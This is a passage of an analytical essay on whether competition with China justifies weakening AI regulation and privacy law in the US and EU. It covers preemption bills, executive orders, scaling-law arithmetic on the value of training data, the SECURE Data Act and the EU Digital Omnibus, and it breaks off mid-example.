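The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of large technology companies, traced the argument's history in *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* (2023). In its account, rivalry with China grew from an occasional talking point into an institutional position as companies, the armed forces and officials began to work together on AI policy. They met, among other places, on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it.

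Companies were using the argument before today's chatbots existed, and against rules unrelated to AI safety. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in April 2018, a photographer captured his notes. If senators proposed breaking up Facebook, he was to answer that a break-up would strengthen Chinese companies. In March 2025 OpenAI applied similar reasoning to state AI laws, telling the White House that burdensome ones could benefit China. In the same submission, which Abiri quotes, it described "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

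AI Now's *Artificial Power* (2025) describes a second phase, in which companies still ask the government not to interfere but also want its help with investment, energy and land for data centres. They cite the same rivalry as a reason for this help.

AI Now campaigns against the power of these companies, and its history doesn't establish whether the premises are true. It does weaken executives' warnings as evidence, because when executives give the same reason for opposing antitrust action in 2018 and state AI laws in 2025, listeners learn little about the particular law. A company could make its warning more persuasive by estimating how many weeks the law would delay it.

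### The ten-year moratorium

The first big test in Congress came in May 2025, when a House committee approved a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The full House passed it that month as part of a huge budget bill. Government Technology's *House Republicans Push 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation* cites a California law the ban would have blocked, which requires developers to post documentation of their training data online. Supporters warned that without the ban the United States would lose the AI race to China.

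Under the ban, states could keep laws that promoted AI but could not enforce laws that limited it. The ban also came with no national rules to fill the gap. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI describes it as replacing state AI laws with "essentially nothing". That is hard to reconcile with the complaint about the patchwork of state laws, which is an argument for a single standard.

The ban's supporters in the Senate offered to shorten it to five years, but in July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it, so no state had to stop enforcing its AI laws. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted with the majority once it was clearly going to fail. Still, the race argument had not been enough to get protections removed with nothing in their place. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that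 Republican lawmakers circulated new preemption language that November. That attempt also failed.

### The December 2025 executive order

On 11 December 2025 Trump tried to curb state AI laws without going through Congress. In Executive Order 14365 he told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge those laws. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, and gave the Commerce Department until 11 March 2026 to publish a list of such laws. Trump described the country as in a race with its adversaries. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* quotes the order's conclusion that American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

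The order took effect immediately, but it binds federal officials, not the states. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued within days that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The administration would need a court to strike them down or Congress to override them.

The order's main target was Colorado's AI Act of 2024, the only state law it singled out. The act covered AI used in important decisions about jobs, health care and housing, and required developers and the businesses using their tools to check for bias. xAI sued to block it in April 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the suit. The department based its legal argument on equality, not on China, saying the law forced companies to prevent unintended differences between groups while excusing some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

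The Justice Department cited the AI race among its policy reasons for joining the suit against Colorado's AI law. Its press release, as quoted in Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, tied "success in the AI race" to removing barriers to "innovation and adoption across sectors". Mekelburg's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* reports that the department described the law as a danger to the country's position "as the global AI leader". These claims make the most sense if leadership means adoption. An employer who has to check a hiring tool for bias may buy it later, or not at all. The same check would hardly delay the training of a frontier model, and any harm from removing it would have fallen on job applicants and patients.

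No judge ruled on the law. Colorado agreed not to enforce it against xAI while the case was pending, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notices to the public. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado's legislators had been trying to amend the act before the Justice Department got involved, so federal pressure may have sped up a retreat that had already begun.

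In July the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed its law by then.

The Justice Department also backed xAI in its lawsuit against Minnesota (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Minnesota had banned AI tools that produce realistic nude images from pictures of clothed people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI argued that the ban violated free speech. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that on 4 September the judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI appealed. A ban on fake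 nude pictures seems unlikely to affect which country builds the best models.

At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) still left open whether the task force or the commission would win a court ruling before Congress acted. The order may have discouraged states from passing new laws, but any such effect would be hard to detect.

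### The Obernolte–Trahan bills

In June 2026, two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a draft Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws for three years, but only those "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, report serious incidents, and hire licensed outside auditors to judge whether their precautions were adequate, first within a year of the law's passage and then every six months.

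The draft's sponsors cited leadership as a reason to regulate. Obernolte said the draft would help ensure that the country "continues to lead the world in AI", and Trahan said it would let the United States "set the global standard", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Neither statement named China. A year earlier, politicians had cited the race as a reason to have neither state nor federal rules, so the wish to lead evidently does not determine how much regulation a country should have.

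The draft would still override California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, along with part of a law on watermarking AI-generated content, Trahan's office confirmed. It was also unclear which other state laws the draft would override. A state law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive, but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that a law requiring changes to how a chatbot is trained or tested might not.

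Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill turned a minimum for state protections into a maximum. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House, by contrast, was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. The Institute for Law & AI thought the draft should not pass as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

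The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July with Trahan as a cosponsor, moved in that direction. It would bar new state obligations on AI developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, and protect children. The bill's duties also depend on company size. Yearly audits would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Continuous outside assessment would apply only above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. Companies of that size can afford auditors, so the worry about small firms hardly applies to this bill. Obernolte again said the bill would keep the United States "the global leader in AI", in a statement quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill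 to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. In November Democrats won control of the House for the session beginning in January. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. That would answer Carson's objection but bring back some of the patchwork, since developers would again have to follow the strictest state. As of 29 November 2026, Broadband Breakfast listed an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement among the attempts to override state AI laws, but no statute.

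### The delay of the EU AI Act

The European Union also delayed some of its AI rules, with much less talk of rivals. Its AI Act, in force since 2024, places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, lending, education and policing. These duties were to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The EU adopted a delay in June 2026, so nobody has yet had to comply with the postponed duties.

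The Commission gave mainly practical reasons for the delay. The technical standards for compliance were late, some member states had not appointed the authorities who would enforce the rules, and businesses complained about the cost. Critics could check such claims, for example by finding out whether the standards were in fact late. European officials also wanted to catch up with other countries, but they emphasised this less when defending the delay. It was part of a wider simplification programme inspired by Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which compared Europe unfavourably with the United States and China.

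European developers were well behind the frontier before the high-risk duties were due to begin, which matters for anyone who cites Europe as proof that regulation loses the race. Companies may have invested less because they expected the duties, but they cannot have lost time complying with rules that did not yet apply.

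## The claim that weaker privacy produces better AI

Privacy law gives the claim that regulation loses the race its most specific form, because AI models learn from data and privacy law limits who can collect it. The *data-advantage argument* holds that a country with fewer limits on collecting personal data will build better AI. It has three links:

1. With fewer limits, companies and government agencies collect more data about people.
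2. With more data, developers train better models.
3. With better models, the country takes or keeps the lead.

For the claim to be true, all three links have to hold. The extra data also has to be personal, because privacy laws do little to stop developers from using weather records or computer code.

### The argument in Washington, 2018 to 2021

Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor and former president of Google China, gave the argument its best-known slogan in an interview with the Boston radio station WBUR (2018). "In the age of AI, data is the new oil," he said, and China would be the new Saudi Arabia. Lee thought the era of research breakthroughs, in which the United States led, was over. Success now depended on applying AI, he argued, and China had many engineers and far more data.

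Mark Zuckerberg had made a narrower version of the argument to the Senate that April. According to VentureBeat's *Mark Zuckerberg is betting AI will address Facebook's biggest problems*, he accepted that companies should get special consent for face recognition, but warned that American companies still had to be able to innovate in that area or they would "fall behind Chinese competitors".

Eric Schmidt proposed a policy based on this argument while he chaired the National Security Commission on AI. At a U.S. House hearing on 17 September 2020, Representative Elise Stefanik asked him how to get past obstacles such as official secrecy and companies' rights over their data. Schmidt said that AI "eats data" and that "the more data the better". He also said he would like "a broad research exemption" that let researchers use data that others were already collecting, with safeguards for privacy.

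Yet Schmidt and his vice-chair, Robert Work, went on to describe obstacles that had little to do with privacy law. Schmidt complained that agencies kept their data in separate databases that nobody could connect. Work recalled Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse surveillance video, which stalled because the military had classified the footage the project needed for training. He asked what would happen if they declassified it, and doing so turned out to be easy and harmless.

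Schmidt was also more supportive of privacy law than his remark about data suggests. In the *Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2020), given to another House committee that January as a private citizen, he called for both wider access to government datasets and "enhancing privacy rules". He cited a survey in which 70 per cent of Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 25 per cent of Americans. If mistrust keeps people from using AI, stronger privacy protection could help a country lead in adoption.

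Critics still saw a threat in the exemption. In the Libertarian Institute's *How the Military is Using Your Data to Fight China* (2020), Ken Silva warned that Pentagon researchers would end up with access to everybody's data, though he conceded that commission members had not publicly asked for direct access to companies' consumer records.

The commission's own members did not all believe in China's advantage. Jason Matheny, who sat on it while directing CSET, said that data is not "a general-purpose resource", as CSET's *R&D Funding Will Help U.S. Retain AI Lead Over China* records. Footage of shoppers will not teach a system to recognise a submarine, and CSET's *Messier than Oil* raises the same doubt about military AI in general. Matt Sheehan of the think tank MacroPolo had already split data into quantity, depth, quality, diversity and access. On quantity, where Lee's case looked strongest,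 he judged the two countries level, according to the South China Morning Post's *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage?*

The argument continued after the commission ended. Schmidt later founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, and its *National Data Action Plan* (December 2022) urged the United States to treat its data with the same urgency as its new industrial and defence policies.

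### Schneier's objection

In *AI Can Thrive in Open Societies*, published in Foreign Policy in June 2019, the security specialist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist James Waldo agreed that machine learning needs large datasets but denied that the system with the most data is automatically the best. The data also has to be relevant and suitably varied. A face-recognition system trained only on images of white men will do badly on everyone else, however many of those images developers add.

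Schneier also said that no amount of data can replace a good learning algorithm or a way to tell which of two versions of a system is better. His example was the board game go. DeepMind, a British AI company, first trained its AlphaGo program on a huge number of games played by people. A year later it built AlphaZero, which used no human games and learned by playing against itself.

Go suits that method unusually well because a computer can apply the rules and determine who won. Nobody can generate a stranger's face or medical history so easily, and Schneier acknowledged that abstract games are a special case. He showed that data alone is not enough. A defender of the data-advantage argument can accept this and reply that, between two equally skilled developers, the one with more relevant data will still do better, which is almost exactly what three economists tested.

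### Evidence from Chinese face recognition

*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) studies Chinese companies that sell face-recognition software to the police and other public security agencies. A company with a contract from one of these agencies may get to work with the agency's surveillance video. One contract, with a city police department in Heilongjiang province, required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. Companies can then reuse the data, or algorithms they trained on it, in products for shops.

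A simple comparison of companies with and without contracts would mislead, because a contract also brings money, prestige and political connections. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared companies that had all won a public security contract. They called a first contract "data-rich" if it came from a prefecture, a Chinese administrative area, with more high-resolution cameras per person than the median, and "data-scarce" if it came from one with fewer. They then counted each company's new software and estimated

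effect of data = (change after a data-rich contract) − (change after a data-scarce contract).

The study used nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and official software registrations. Its summary figures for first public security contracts cover 387 companies with data-rich contracts and 532 with data-scarce ones.

Both groups produced more software after winning a contract, but the increase was larger in the data-rich group. After one year its companies had released about 1.0 more commercial products than the others, and after three years about 1.9 more, an increase of 20.2 per cent on the pre-contract level. They also produced 2.9 more products for government, an increase of 51.9 per cent, so the commercial gain did not come from neglecting government work.

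The companies with data-rich contracts were already older and richer, which could have explained the result. But the two groups' output had not been diverging before the contracts, and the estimate barely changed when the economists controlled for each company's age, funding and earlier software. The effect also held when they excluded Beijing and Shanghai, and when they included only companies that won contracts outside their home province, where they had fewer political connections.

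This is the best evidence for the second link, but it has gaps. Beraja and colleagues used the number of cameras nearby to infer how much data a company received, without seeing what the police handed over. They counted products but did not test their accuracy. A machine-learning program sorted the software by customer with a median accuracy of 72 per cent, so some products labelled "commercial" probably were not commercial.

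The study also provides little evidence about the first link. All the companies worked in China under the same national privacy rules but differed in their access to data that the state had already collected. A government could provide such access without loosening the rules for private companies, and the data need not come from cameras. Beraja and colleagues mention health records and satellite data as other possibilities. They add that giving data to selected companies could discourage new ones and slow the industry as a whole. They ask whether surveillance states have an advantage in AI but leave the question open, although in *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues argue that autocracy and innovation can reinforce each other.

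### What the GDPR did to data and innovation

The first link is easier to test in Europe, where the GDPR has applied since May 2018. The law requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and to collect no more than they need. Several studies found drawbacks consistent with the data-advantage argument.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compares European companies with similar American ones, using seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. In response to the GDPR, the European companies stored 26 per cent less data and did 15 per cent less processing. They behaved as if data had become about 20 per cent more expensive.

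New products suffered as well. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and estimated that the GDPR drove out about a third of them and that the arrival of new ones fell by half. Nobody can predict which apps will succeed, so some that would have been popular probably never appeared. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) found that venture investment in European technology companies also fell relative to investment in American ones, at least in the short run.

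Less data did not always mean worse predictions, however. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, examined a company that tracks shoppers on travel websites and predicts what they will buy. After the GDPR took effect, the company could no longer track about 12.5 per cent of consumers. But it could track the rest for longer, probably because the people who opted out were those who used to delete their tracking files and reappear as new visitors. The economists found no significant decline in the company's ability to predict purchases.

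Europe's experience supports the first link and leaves the second in doubt. It also shows that privacy rules can reduce innovation in a way the data-advantage argument leaves out. A small app developer may give up because it cannot afford a lawyer, even if it never wanted much data. None of these studies measured the quality of an AI model. The GDPR also does not explain well why Europe lags behind the frontier of AI, because OpenAI and Google have to follow it in the EU too.

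China is a less clear example of "fewer limits" than Lee's slogan suggests. According to CSET, a 2017 cybersecurity law greatly increased companies' duties to protect data, while making it easier for officials to demand that data. The government also holds much of the country's data. Former premier Li Keqiang put the share at 80 per cent in a remark that Beraja and colleagues quote. A Chinese company without a government contract may therefore have less data than the size of the population implies.

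### What language models learn from

Lee and Zuckerberg spoke before today's chatbots existed, and they were talking about systems that recognise faces or predict what people will click. The frontier models that governments now compete over learn mainly from text and code. Police video contains little of either, so while it may help a company build systems that recognise pedestrians, it will not help a model write software or prove a theorem.

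*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) gives an unusually full account of the training data for DeepMind's Chinchilla model. Web pages made up 55 per cent of the text, books 30, news 10, computer code 4 and Wikipedia 1. DeepMind had more text than it needed, and used only about a fifth of its news collection and an eighth of its code. Web pages contain a great deal of personal information, so a privacy law can still affect this kind of training. But the information was already public, and a developer in any country could have copied most of it.

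Hoffmann and colleagues also provided strong evidence that more text makes a better model. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, and they trained it on about four times as much text with the same amount of computing. It answered 67.6 per cent of the questions correctly on a broad exam, compared with 60.0 per cent for Gopher. Developers had been training their models on too little text for their size. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that balancing size and data in this way had the same effect as using between 1.75 and 4 times as much computing power, with the largest gains for the largest models.

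### How much a second helping of data adds

The same work makes it possible to estimate what extra data is worth. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because people's writing is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third, the data term, shrinks as the developer adds text. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

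Doubling the data divides the third term by 2 to the power 0.28, which is about 1.21. The term therefore falls by about 18 per cent, whatever the starting point. For a model of Chinchilla's size, starting from the 1.4 trillion tokens that DeepMind used, three doublings give:

| Training tokens | Data term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| 2.8 trillion | 0.134 | 1.908 |
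| 5.6 trillion | 0.111 | 1.884 |
| 11.2 trillion | 0.091 | 1.865 |

The first doubling of the text lowers the total loss by 1.5 per cent, and each later doubling lowers it by less. The developer would need about twelve times as much text to halve the data term. If a strict privacy law removed a tenth of the original text, the data term would rise by 3 per cent and the total loss by about a quarter of one per cent.

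These figures are an illustration from 2022 and do not describe a current frontier model. The fit was also faulty because DeepMind's fitting program stopped too early, as Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* after reconstructing much of the data from a published chart. With their corrected values (B = 2,085 and β = 0.366), the data term starts less than half as large but shrinks faster, and the first doubling lowers the total loss by only 0.9 per cent.

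A small change in loss can still matter because loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a model may improve greatly at one task while barely changing at others. The formula also treats every token as equally useful. If the missing tenth held nearly all the examples of doctors talking to patients, the model would get worse at those conversations. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that the best balance between model size and data varies considerably between datasets, which fits Schneier's point that the kind of data matters.

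Training on more text also takes more computing power. Training requires roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens of training text, so doubling the data for the same model doubles the computation. If computing power is fixed, the developer has to shrink the model to train on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that this makes the result worse beyond about 20 tokens per parameter, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains why that ratio stays nearly constant as computing power grows. A country short of advanced chips, as China is under American export controls, may be unable to make full use of the data it has.

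There are two reasons to think that developers will still want more text. First, larger training runs need more of it. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, would take about 41 trillion tokens if all the computing went on text. Second, that ratio minimises only the computing needed for training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often deliberately use far more text per parameter, because a small model trained on a lot of text takes little computing to run.

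### Data that developers make themselves

Developers have responded to this demand partly by producing data. Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes using a language model to reword existing text, which provides more training data without collecting new information about people. An early version of K2 answered about 29 per cent of a set of factual questions correctly after training once on each of ten rewordings, compared with 24 per cent after training ten times on the original.

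Training on tasks can further reduce the need for human examples. DeepSeek's report on R1 (2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, that practised on mathematics and programming problems. A program checked each answer, and the training strengthened whatever had led to correct ones. The model's score on a demanding American mathematics competition rose from about 16 per cent to more than 70, although DeepSeek had shown it no human examples of how to reason through the problems. AlphaZero learned go in a similar way. Good problems, reliable ways to check answers and computing power for millions of attempts become the scarce resources, and none of them depends much on privacy law.

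The method has limits. DeepSeek began with a model that had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and a program can check a proof more easily than it can check advice to someone going through a divorce. Records of real conversations are valuable for training models to give that kind of advice. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would train on consumers' chats unless they opted out, which it probably would not have done if made-up conversations worked just as well. The data-advantage argument therefore has some force for language models, because these chats are private and a law could prevent companies from training on them.

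### Whether the extra data produces a national lead

The third link fails if the rival can get the same data. The United States has no general federal privacy law, and companies there collect and sell personal information on a large scale. CSET points out that Chinese buyers can purchase American advertising data, while Americans cannot buy the Chinese equivalent. The rival can also steal data, and large collections are attractive targets. CIGI's *Taking the Wrong Lesson from China's AI Strategy* argues that if the US government merged its agencies' records into one dataset, as some admirers of China's approach would like, hackers could steal it much more easily than many separate ones.

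CSET accepts Lee's premise that no country can lead in AI without very large datasets, but reaches the opposite conclusion. It recommends strong limits on what companies may collect about people in the United States, partly to keep the data from China. Matt Pottinger and David Feith likewise saw the rivalry as a reason to guard personal data more closely. In a New York Times essay that the think tank CNAS (2021) reposted, they warned that China was absorbing other countries' data while walling off its own, and that Washington had no visible strategy in response.

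Comparisons between countries do not settle whether weaker privacy produces better AI. The United States leads in language models and has few federal limits on what companies collect, which fits the claim, but it also has far more computing power. Chinese companies became world leaders in face recognition with help from police data, but police cameras have not put China ahead in language models. An American legislator weighing a privacy bill would need to know which kind of AI it might slow down. A ban on selling location records, for instance, could hurt companies that target advertisements, but it would remove almost no training data from a model that learns from books, code and mathematics problems.

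## How competition enters privacy and copyright law

In 2026, American legislators were considering a privacy bill that its Republican sponsors said would protect people's data and help the country compete with China. EU governments were revising their data protection law that year to make AI training easier, and AI companies and authors were already fighting over whether developers may copy books without paying. People cited foreign competitors in all three disputes. Evidence about the race should decide whether a change in the law is wise if competition is the reason for it, but when competition is an extra argument for something politicians or companies wanted anyway, their other reasons deserve more attention.

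### The SECURE Data Act

Congress has passed privacy laws for particular kinds of records, such as credit reports and video rentals, rather than a general one, and 24 states have passed general privacy laws. Nearly all of the state laws let people see, correct and delete the data a company holds about them and opt out of its sale. Some states go further. In Maryland, according to EPIC's *Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald* (2026), companies may collect only what they reasonably need to provide the product a customer asked for, and may not sell sensitive data at all.

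Representative John Joyce of Pennsylvania introduced the SECURE Data Act in April 2026, with only Republicans as cosponsors. It would replace the state laws with one national standard:

- People could opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data and certain automated decisions.
- Companies would need a person's consent (an opt-in) before processing sensitive data.
- Companies would have to practise *data minimization*, which means collecting only the personal data needed for a given purpose. Here the purpose would be whatever the company had disclosed to its customers.
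- The act would override any state law that "relates to" its provisions, a phrase that Zweifel-Keegan and Botero (2026), in *SECURE Data Act*, expect to sweep away state privacy laws and registries of data brokers.
- Individuals could not sue. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would enforce the act, after giving a company 45 days to fix any violation.

The data minimization rule matters most for AI. Fitzgerald's eight-year-old son plays football, and every league he joins makes her download a new app to see the schedule. If the maker of one of these apps listed "training AI systems" among its purposes, the bill would let it collect whatever it reasonably needed for that training, which is a great deal. In Maryland it could collect only what it needed to run the schedule. The bill would let Fitzgerald opt out of the sale of her data, but if she objected to the training,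 her main choice would be to do without the app.

At a subcommittee hearing on 3 June 2026, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the full Energy and Commerce Committee, defended the bill. "We're not competing with Europe to regulate," he said. "We're competing with China to innovate." Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) gives his last word as "regulate", but the transcript Hendrix (2026) published as *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hosts Hearing* and the news agency IANS's *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (2026) both have "innovate". Guthrie repeated the contrast later in the hearing, again with "innovate", and added that "we don't want to be China either".

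He and his colleagues said more about Europe than about China. Representative Russell Fry cited research showing that technology start-ups declined in Europe after the GDPR took effect, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *CMT Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Establishing a Federal Data Privacy Law*. Good evidence supports this. Guthrie went further and said that the European and American economies were the same size 20 years ago and that the American one is now twice as large. In 2024 the American economy was about one and a half times the size of the EU's at market exchange rates, and much of the gap had opened before the GDPR applied in 2018. Guthrie acknowledged that energy policy and Britain's departure had also contributed.

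If the GDPR has been costly, that is a reason not to copy it, but it isn't evidence that Maryland's rule holds back American AI. American developers built their lead over China while the states were passing these laws.

Lawmakers have also cited the same rivalry to argue for stricter rules. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, Guthrie's Republican predecessor, said in 2023 that her subcommittee had held a hearing on privacy "to ensure America's global competitive edge against China", according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chair Rodgers*. She wanted a strong national standard to "rein in Big Tech". The bill she drafted in 2024 with Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator, would have limited companies to the data they needed for the product a customer had requested, much as Maryland does. At the 2026 hearing, the Democrat Kevin Mullin said that foreign adversaries had legally bought location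 data that could track American soldiers. Concern about China can therefore be a reason to let companies hold more data or to restrict what they hold.

Fitzgerald told the subcommittee that passing the bill would be worse than having no federal law. She called its standard "weaker than the weakest state law". That may be a slight exaggeration, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape* finds the bill closest to some of the narrower state laws, such as Kentucky's and Utah's. She also objected to the 45-day grace period. Texas has sued the insurer Allstate for secretly collecting and selling drivers' location data. Under the bill, a company that did this could escape a penalty by stopping once the authorities wrote to it.

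Representative Jay Obernolte replied that the weakest state standard is no standard. People in 26 states still have none, so the bill would be an improvement for them. It probably also disappointed some in the industry, since the think tank ITIF (2025) had urged the committee to leave out data minimization and the right to delete data, and the sponsors included both, though with a weak form of minimization. But Obernolte did not explain in his reply why people in Maryland should lose protection so that people in Mississippi can gain some. Congress could set a minimum and let states exceed it, as it has done in most of its earlier privacy laws.

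The sponsors answered that companies need uniform rules. Ashli Watts, who heads the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce, said a patchwork of state privacy laws could cost the economy as much as $1 trillion, with small businesses bearing a fifth of it. Those numbers match a 2022 ITIF estimate, which covers ten years and assumes that all 50 states pass separate laws. Goodloe, who spoke for business software companies at the same hearing, said the existing laws are "remarkably consistent", which suggests a smaller cost so far. But she worried that at least 30 amendments were making them less consistent.

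Competition with China seems to have been a minor reason for the bill. Its structure comes from a draft that circulated in Washington state in 2019 and became law in Virginia in 2021. Fitzgerald says technology companies wrote the original. Guthrie denied that they had written his bill and said he had modelled it on Kentucky's law, which legislators passed unanimously and a Democratic governor signed. On either account, the main provisions existed before anyone in Congress presented them as a way to beat China. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committees on Energy and Commerce and Financial Services Introduce Pair of Privacy Bills* lists powers under a heading on "American Leadership", but they concern trade in data and protection from foreign adversaries, not developing AI.

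By December 2026 the bill had almost no chance of becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) showed no formal action on the bill after it was referred to committee in April. In September a privacy specialist told Quinlan (2026), in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, that the chance of a general privacy law that year was "vanishingly small". Democrats won both chambers in November. Frank Pallone, who had attacked the bill at the hearing for piling "loophole upon loophole", is in line to replace Guthrie as chair, according to Bracy (2026), in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new session opens on 3 January 2027. Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, expects no federal override of state privacy laws for at least two years.

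Earlier bills failed for reasons that had little to do with China. In 2022 the committee approved a much stricter one 53 to 2, but the full House never voted on it. A privacy lawyer told Quinlan that some of these bills failed because lawmakers from California and other states would not let Congress override their states' laws.

### The EU's Digital Omnibus

In Europe, the GDPR gives everyone the kind of general privacy protection that Congress has failed to enact. A company that wants to train a model on personal data in the EU can ask people for consent or rely on what the GDPR calls a *legitimate interest*. To rely on a legitimate interest, the company must have a lawful aim, need the data to achieve it, and weigh its own interest against those of the people concerned. If theirs weigh more, it may not use the data on this basis. Europe's data protection authorities said in December 2024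 that AI training can pass this test, depending on the case.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen these rules as part of its Digital Omnibus, the package that also included the delay to the AI Act. It wanted three changes that bear on training:

- Data would stop counting as personal for a company that could not itself identify the person, even if somebody else could.
- A new Article 88c would state that developing and running AI can be a legitimate interest.
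- Developers could keep some sensitive data, for example about health or religion, in their training sets if they had tried to filter it out.

The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. It rejected the new definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the EU's data protection supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, had warned that the definition "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The Council instead proposed rules on pseudonymisation, the practice of replacing names with codes. It kept the clause on AI, now numbered 88bis, and added safeguards to the exception for sensitive data.

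Competitiveness was the main public reason for the changes to the GDPR, but AI was only part of what the Commission meant by it. Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister who spoke for the Council, said the measures would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation", but he did not name a rival. European governments hope to catch up, whereas Guthrie was defending a lead. Much of what these governments promise is less paperwork, which businesses across the economy had been asking for. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, counts about a dozen simplification packages since February 2025, in fields such as chemicals and farming.

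The fiercest critic is noyb, a Vienna privacy group founded by Max Schrems, whose lawsuits ended two agreements on sending data from the EU to the United States. In noyb's *AI* (2026), Schrems called the Council's text "a digital expropriation of Europeans". The group argues that the text would let companies use almost any personal data "in the context of AI", including decades-old chats and data about people who were never their customers. It also argues that Europe's rivals would benefit most, because American companies hold far more European data than European companies do and have more money to spend on using it.

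The GDPR also binds OpenAI and Google in the EU, so they would benefit from a looser version just as a French start-up would. This is a serious problem for anyone who supports loosening the GDPR as a way to compete. A European company might save more on lawyers in proportion to its size, but it is hard to see how European developers could catch up with American ones if the restriction is lifted for both.

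noyb's claim about "almost any personal data" is less certain. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"), reports that the legal basis would still be the GDPR's existing article on legitimate interest, including a right to object, though he calls that basis shaky. The dispute is about whether a company would still have to weigh its interest against other people's, or the new article would decide in the company's favour in advance.

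### One person's posts under both rules

Suppose Anna, who lives in Vienna, wrote public posts on a social network between 2010 and 2015. In one post she described her treatment for depression, and in several others she named her friend Jonas, who has never had an account. The company that owns the network now wants to train a language model on all of these posts.

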